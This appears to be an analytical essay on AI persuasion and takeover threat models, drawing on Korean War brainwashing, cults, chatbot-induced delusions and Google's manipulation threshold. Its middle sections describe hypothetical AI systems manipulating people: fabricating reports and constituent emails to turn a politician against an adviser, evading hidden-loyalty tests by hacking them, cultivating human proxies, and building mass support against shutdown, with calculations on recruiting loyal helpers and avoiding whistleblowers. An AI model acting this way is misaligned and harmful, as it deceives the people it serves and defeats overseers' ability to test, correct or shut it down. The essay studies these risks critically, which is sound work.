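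Two other studies also do not isolate a chatbot's influence on people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a sycophantic chatbot could lead even an ideally rational user into false certainty, but it does not establish how often this happens. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of real conversations to different chatbots and compared their replies. When 350 more earlier messages were included, the chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30%. The comparison is controlled, but it measures what chatbots write rather than what people come to believe.

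### Who changed, and who only complied?

Outward compliance was common in Korea, where refusing was dangerous and nobody could leave, and much less common at the workshops, where people who weren't interested could go home. In both cases, lasting allegiance was rarer than the first signs of success suggested. It seems to have been concentrated among people who already had a reason to change, such as soldiers who faced discrimination at home or guests who were interested in the movement. The chatbot cases look similar, since many of the people affected were already unwell. In Morrin and colleagues' data, 55% of those who reported harm to themselves had a psychiatric diagnosis.

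But a reason for someone's conversion is easy to find afterward. Most Black prisoners also faced discrimination and still went home. None of these studies measured people's inclinations before the influence began and used them to predict who would convert, so they can't show that prior inclination explains who changes.

Some cases also fit the pattern badly. PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* summarizes a report by psychiatrists who treated a 26-year-old medical professional. She had never been psychotic before and understood how AI worked. However, she had been awake for 36 hours, was taking prescription stimulants, and had a family history of mental health problems. Sleep loss is a much more ordinary vulnerability than a psychotic illness.

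Prisoners on the other side in Korea seem to be a larger exception. When the UN command asked its prisoners whether they would accept being sent home, about four refused for every one who agreed, according to HistoryNet. More than 14,000 of roughly 21,000 Chinese prisoners eventually went to Taiwan. Many of them had fought for the Nationalists before the Communists took them into their own army, so they may not have changed their allegiance. Anti-communist prisoners also controlled some of the camps and attacked men who wanted to go home. Earlier loyalties and compliance under threat could therefore explain much of this result.

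The strongest counterexample is Bennington College, where most students kept the liberal views they had developed over several years there. They learned those views from people they admired, whereas the prisoners in Korea saw their persuaders as enemies, which may partly explain why lasting change was rare among the prisoners.

### Would an AI system run into the same limits?

These efforts were limited partly by a shortage of time for individual attention, which Barnes expects AI to remove. An instructor in a prison camp lectured to many men at once, and the Unification Church needed enough members to keep every guest company all weekend. Most users would also meet an AI system as a helper they had chosen, not as an enemy.

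A chatbot can't stop someone from sleeping or from calling a skeptical relative unless that person lets it take over much of their life. Regular contact alone isn't enough, since eight weeks of covert persuasion about basic income barely changed people's views.

The chatbot cases don't set an upper limit on what AI could do, because they were side effects of products made for other purposes. Responses to delusions also vary widely between models. In the *DelusionEval* tests, about 50% of GPT-4o's replies contained delusional content, such as endorsing a user's delusion, compared with 16% for the newer GPT-5.4. If training can lower that rate, it could presumably raise it too, and nobody knows how many more people would then adopt such beliefs.

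Even a very low success rate could produce many followers. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users. If one in 100,000 of them developed a lasting allegiance to the system, it would have 9,000 followers, more than 400 times the number of Americans who stayed behind after the Korean War.

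## What do takeover scenarios need from the people persuaded?

Takeover scenarios differ in how many people they require and for how long. Some require one employee to take a single action on one afternoon, while others require millions of people to object for years whenever anyone proposes shutting an AI system down. Nine thousand loyal followers would be far more help than the first kind requires but far too little for the second.

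Most of these scenarios are blog or forum posts, and their writers tend to call them speculative. They seldom give numbers, so some entries in this table are inferred from the plots.

| Kind of help | How many people | For how long | Cost to them | Contact with opposing voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single irreversible act | One or a few with the right access | Minutes to days | Seems small if someone has deceived them | Little, especially if they keep it secret |
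| Repeated service by paid or deceived helpers | From about five to dozens | Months or years | Time, and punishment if caught | Daily, from colleagues, friends and the news |
| Lasting trust in an AI adviser | One powerful person, and often their staff | A month for one lie, after a longer period of good advice | Seems close to none | Frequent, but the AI filters much of it |
| A human leader used as a proxy | One, or several in parallel | A year or more | Possible ruin or prison, against a chance of great power | Constant, from rivals, officials and the press |
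| Mass political support | A large part of the public | Years | Small for most, large for the devoted | Constant, in open debate |

### A single act

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, from the AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, describes a takeover that depends on a small favor. A chief executive wants his company's AI systems to be secretly loyal to him. His AI assistant can do the technical work but lacks some of the access it needs, so he asks a few submissive employees for it under the pretext of a confidential security matter. By the time any of them could become suspicious, the company's next model already has the hidden loyalty.

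A human boss makes the request here, which makes it easier to agree to, but an AI system could in principle make a similar request. The helpers' opinions don't have to change for longer than it takes them to act.

A persuader who needs only one person can also ask many. If each person complies with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people complies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

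When a takeover plan needs only one helper, a request can succeed even if almost everyone refuses it. If one person in 1,000 complies and the persuader asks 5,000 people, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99.3%. A request that so few people accept would look ineffective in a persuasion experiment.

But fewer than 5,000 people may be able to do what the plan requires. If only 50 have the right access, the chance falls to about 5%.

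People's answers may also depend on shared circumstances, such as whether the news has just reported a similar trick. Suppose the request fails with everybody nine times out of ten, and works on one person in 100 the other time. On average, one person in 1,000 still complies, but the chance of getting any helper is at most 10%, however many people the persuader asks.

Somebody may also report the request. If one person in 1,000 would report it, then among 5,000 people a report is almost certain, and as likely as a success, so the outcome depends on which comes first. Suppose the persuader asks one person at a time and a single report ends the attempt. If people who would report the request are ten times as common as people who would comply, the persuader succeeds about one time in eleven.

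### Helpers who have to stay loyal

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post about how little persuasive skill a takeover might require, imagines several talented people becoming attached to a likeable AI. The AI wouldn't have to be a mastermind, because five slightly above-average people with different skills could achieve a lot if they all trusted each other through it. But the commenter notes that the engineers and security experts who would be most useful seem less likely than other people to become attached to a chatbot.

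Helpers could also work for money, or without knowing what their work is for. Paid helpers need little persuasion because each month's wages give them a new reason to continue. A deceived helper has to keep believing a lie, and each new task is another chance to notice something is wrong.

Suppose a plan needs 20 helpers for a year, and each stays loyal with probability 95% a month. One helper lasts the year with probability 0.95¹², or 54%. The chance that all 20 do is

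0.95^(20 × 12) ≈ 0.0000045

or about 5 in a million. Shorter plans with fewer people do much better:

| Chance that everyone stays loyal | 1 month | 3 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 helper | 95% | 86% | 54% |
| 5 helpers | 77% | 46% | 5% |
| 20 helpers | 36% | 5% | 0.0005% |

To have a 50% chance of keeping all 20 people loyal for a year, the persuader would need each of them to have a 99.7% chance of staying loyal each month. Involving more people makes a plan more likely to succeed if it needs any one of them to comply, but less likely if it needs all of them to stay loyal.

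The figure of 5 in a million assumes that helpers leave independently. If they always stayed or left together, the chance that all 20 stay would be 54%, the same as for a single helper. Real groups are probably somewhere in between, since friends can keep each other loyal and a scandal can drive them all away at once. If one defector talks the others into leaving, the persuader may lose everyone, but the chance that all 20 stay doesn't change, because the first departure has already ruled that out.

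Helpers also differ in how likely they are to stay loyal. Suppose ten of the 20 each have a 99.9% chance of staying loyal each month and the other ten have a 90.1% chance, so the average is still 95% in the first month. A persuader who could identify the more loyal ten, and needed only them, would have an 89% chance of keeping all ten for a year. Choosing people who are likely to stay loyal could therefore matter more than persuading them well.

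The calculation is so pessimistic partly because it requires every recruit to stay. If the persuader recruits 50 people and needs any 20 of them to remain after a year, the chance that enough will stay is about 98%. But about 23 people will have left by then, and if each has a one-in-ten chance of reporting what they know, the chance of at least one report is about 90%.

Replacing helpers thus works much better when they know so little that it wouldn't matter if they reported it. The AI Futures Project notes that dictators have often used "pawns" who knew little of the overall plan. It also mentions an advantage of larger conspiracies, which is that every insider who joins is one fewer who might blow the whistle.

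An AI could also try to need fewer people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which normally spreads power through society, and argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace all of them. If so, human helpers would have to stay loyal only until machines could do their jobs. A plan that needed 20 people for a year might instead need five people for three months. But an AI that could replace whole armies and workforces would have much less need to persuade anyone.

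### An adviser that is usually right

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* starts with a busy politician whose AI is trying to make them distrust a longtime human adviser. The politician once ignored the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Since then, the politician has listened when the AI disagrees.

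Over a month, the AI tells the politician that the adviser is secretly undermining them. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. The AI fabricates a think tank report claiming that his foreign policy suggestions have been consistently bad. Angry emails, some of them also fabricated by the AI, arrive from constituents about an issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest arguments it can find.

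According to the post, a politician advised by a persuasive AI has good reason to trust it, because it is their most competent adviser and nearly everything it tells them is true. They may never think to check a false claim. People miss this when they imagine the AI as a salesman, because a customer knows that a salesman wants something and is on guard.

In this kind of persuasion, the false belief about the adviser has to last only until the politician dismisses him. Trust in the AI has to last much longer, but each piece of good advice renews it, so an AI can be useful for years and lie only a few times.

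The author answers the objection that governments will adopt AI too slowly for it to influence them by noting that adoption is already under way. In January 2026, for example, the US defense secretary announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The author also answers the objection that people resist believing what they have no incentive to believe, arguing that useful advice gives them a general incentive to believe the AI on any subject. Officials who distrust a very capable AI will also work more slowly and may lose out to those who trust it.

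The author doubts the last objection, that the truth will come out because the adviser can defend himself, partly because the AI may decide which messages and articles the politician sees. Even if the adviser protests in person, the politician may treat what he says as one argument against many. A rival AI could expose the lie, but only if its goals favored doing so and it had the opportunity. Hearing two AI systems accuse each other might also confuse the politician.

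I find the general mechanism plausible, but the conditions in the vignette strongly favor the AI. It influences the politician, the staff, the think tank and the constituents' emails, and no other AI system exposes it. The author acknowledges that the post assumes pessimistic conditions and no precautions. Still, such an AI would have more chances to persuade than the chatbot that covertly argued about basic income, since a politician might ask it about colleagues and policy every day.

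The author says such an AI could persuade most people of something slightly crazy, like the adviser's betrayal, but not that 1 + 1 = 3. The author doubts that it would need to persuade them of anything that absurd.

### A leader who already wants power

An AI seeking political power could find an ambitious person and help them get it. According to *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, it could support a "portfolio of human proxies" and put more effort into those who make progress. The post doesn't predict that a takeover will happen this way, because an AI might have faster options, but it argues that history shows this is possible. Humans have taken over countries, and twentieth-century dictators had enough power to order the construction of whatever an AI might need.

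The author considers the heads of AI companies the most obvious targets. They already expect AI to turn out well and are probably biased toward what they helped build. One of them could give an AI influence over software used almost everywhere and access to nearly a billion users.

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the takeover lasts more than a year. The chief executive starts planning in July 2027 because he fears that the government will push him aside. His AI systems help him eliminate rival projects and quietly promote favorable stories about him on social media. In late 2028, a politician with close ties to him wins the presidency. The chief executive gradually replaces the president's advisers with his own people and becomes the real ruler without having to stage an open coup.

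This man wanted power before the AI offered to help, so the persuader doesn't have to make a new attitude last. He only has to keep believing that the AI is on his side, which is true in the scenario. But the forecasters note that events would look the same from the outside if the AI were exploiting him and planned to turn on him later. They suggest that this risk might deter a chief executive from trying. Davidson and colleagues similarly expect that a coup using deceptively misaligned AI could succeed for a while, until the AI took power itself.

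Members of the AI Futures Project estimate the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming that AI itself doesn't take over. These are guesses about ambitious humans with loyal AI, so they don't measure how likely an AI is to find a willing proxy.

Both the leader in the scenario and the government hear plenty of opposing voices. Rival chief executives distrust the leader and demand to test his AI for hidden loyalties. The tests fail because the AI can detect them and hack the equipment, and officials attribute the rivals' remaining suspicions to envy. The plan survives opposition largely because the AI can deceive its testers, which is a different skill from changing people's minds.

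### A public that doesn't want a shutdown

Of these takeover scenarios, the one in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a forum post, involves persuading the most people. Its AI can influence beliefs on a large scale but can't yet seize physical infrastructure safely. It runs in a few large data centers, so people could still shut it down. The AI therefore spends a long time making a shutdown unwelcome to as many people as possible, and seeks more direct power only later.

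The post also discusses whether the AI could win over just the few people who run it. This could split the company unless all the important people were persuaded at nearly the same time. Even if they were, outsiders such as legislators, the public or another country might become alarmed and force a shutdown.

A mass movement doesn't need everyone to be loyal or to believe the same thing. The AI in the post gives different groups different reasons to support it. Devoted followers treat it almost as a god. Moderate supporters see the religious language as a metaphor for a good economic partnership, and cynics conclude that the AI will win anyway and they had better join. The author expects a real movement to include everyone from true believers to opportunists, as past political movements have.

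Most supporters would have to do very little, such as keep using the product, vote for a friendly candidate or complain when someone proposes new restrictions. Individual supporters could come and go, as long as enough remained at any time. The #keep4o campaign is a small example, but it was a dispute between a company and its customers. Support for an AI that a government considered dangerous would face much stronger opposition.

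The author calls the scenario very uncertain and lists several conditions for it. AI progress would have to stall for a long time at a level where AI can persuade people but has no quicker way to take over. One AI would also have to be well ahead of the rest, because a rival with a faster route would probably use it first. The author scored the world only 2 out of 10 on that condition, and 3 out of 10 on AI's current ability to influence people. The author gave 8 out of 10 for how unthinkable a shutdown already is, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI persuasion.

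### Evolution should have made people hard to manipulate

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that AI could easily talk people into important actions. Our ancestors lived among others who would have gained from manipulating them, so natural selection should have left few easy ways to manipulate us. She adds that the CIA's MKUltra program sought extreme methods of manipulation without much success, although she suspects it wasn't run very well. Ordinary persuasion doesn't seem to produce dramatic conversions either. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

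Barnes applies the argument to short interactions with someone people have no reason to trust. It therefore gives us reason to doubt that an unknown chatbot could persuade someone to do it a serious favor, but much less reason to doubt that an assistant could after giving them good advice for two years. The argument is also about most people, so a plan that needs one helper can still work even if evolution has protected 999 people in 1,000.

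As evidence on the other side, Barnes mentions that brain damage and some neurological conditions can make people firmly believe that impostors have replaced their families, so minds can hold a belief despite overwhelming evidence against it. Giving someone a belief of the persuader's choosing seems much harder, but she speculates that beliefs about whom to trust might be easier to manipulate, and that this might be part of how cults work.

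A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* draws a different conclusion from evolution, arguing that humans should be closer to the limits of persuasion than of mathematics. Persuading others has long helped people have more children, while proving theorems has not. AI would then surpass us in mathematics long before it did so in persuasion. The commenter may be right about understanding people, but the AI that beat champion debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues won mostly by writing more and faster. An AI with advantages like that may not need better insight into people.

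### Societies push back

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of an argument with a friend who thinks there is "mostly an efficient market for power". On this view, if there were an easy way to gain power, someone would probably have used it already, and others would have learned to defend against it. A computer stays vulnerable until someone fixes it, but people notice when something strange happens and change how they behave.

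The post's author replies that individuals have nevertheless taken over countries. A skeptic could say that men like Lenin were lucky to live in unstable times, but the author answers that Lenin failed for years until war created an opportunity. An AI could also wait for a crisis, or it might help cause one, and AI might cause one anyway through unemployment. Dictators have also tended to seek power openly and with unusual skill, which suggests that their success wasn't pure luck.

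These examples show that a takeover with human help is possible, but not how often an attempt would succeed. We remember the few who became dictators, and the author accepts that most people with such ambitions fail. Backing many proxies would improve the odds only if exposing one didn't expose the others. After a failed attempt, people would probably also watch AI systems more closely, so a tenth attempt might be much harder than the first.

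How well pushback works depends on what people can see. A mass movement is public, and its opponents would have years to organize. But a single secret act could be over before any outsider knew of it, and a politician's trust in an adviser might never look unusual. Widespread AI propaganda could also weaken pushback by making it harder for people to agree on what was happening.

### Few experiments ask people to harm themselves

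In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest, because they think human persuaders are already close to the limit of what is possible. They add that tests of AI persuasion seldom measure whether people will act against their self-interest. In one set of tests, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do without any pressure. Such tests are weak evidence of whether AI could get people to do something dangerous.

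The critical reply *AI is not normal technology* disputes the prediction about self-interest. In the experiments where AI has since beaten expert persuaders, participants risked at most a £1 bonus. So the prediction remains largely untested, and it would be hard to test ethically, since researchers can't ask participants to risk their jobs or go to prison.

One possible reply is that the helpers in these scenarios don't think they are acting against their own interests. The employees in the chief executive's company think they are helping with security, and the politician expects to get rid of a disloyal adviser. A persuader who deceives people about the consequences, as fraudsters already do, doesn't have to overcome their self-interest.

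The reply is strongest when the deception has to last only a short time. Someone who helps with a harmful project for a year has many chances to find out what it is for. A helper who finds out would have to choose between the project and their own safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would then apply in full. The objection applies least to the ambitious leader, who knows the risks and hopes to gain control of a country.

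Their prediction also compares AI with trained people, but a takeover might not require AI to be more persuasive than they are. An AI only as persuasive as a good fraudster could still talk to far more people at once.

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google formally defines when AI persuasion becomes dangerous enough to require extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the definition that September, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps it. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

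A model reaches Google's threshold if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen "over the course of interactions with the model", and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale as a result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

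The wording specifies that the change happens while people are interacting with the model, but sets no minimum time for which they must keep a new belief or continue a new behavior. "Systematically" could mean that the effect works on many people or on many occasions, but neither meaning requires it to outlast the conversation. A model could therefore reach the threshold by keeping people misinformed for years, or by getting people to do one very harmful thing each, even if they all changed their minds the next day.

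This is a sensible way to write a safety threshold, since a brief change can do lasting damage. But a developer can test for that threshold without measuring how long the change lasts. In a study published in March, Google DeepMind (2026) measured people's attitudes before and after a conversation, gave them a chance to act, and then debriefed them. After a debriefing, a survey a month later can't show how long the manipulation would have lasted if participants hadn't been told what the study was about.

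The threshold also appears in the part of the framework about misuse, which covers people using a model to cause harm. An AI system that manipulated people for its own purposes would fall under the part about misalignment, where the thresholds concern stealth, awareness of its situation and the ability to speed up or automate AI research, and don't mention persuasion.

Google recommends less security for models that reach the manipulation threshold than for models that could automate its AI research. One reason is that social defenses against large-scale manipulation are viable, which resembles the skeptics' argument that societies push back. Another is that the harm would develop relatively slowly. Both reasons fit a mass political movement much better than a single act by a deceived employee.
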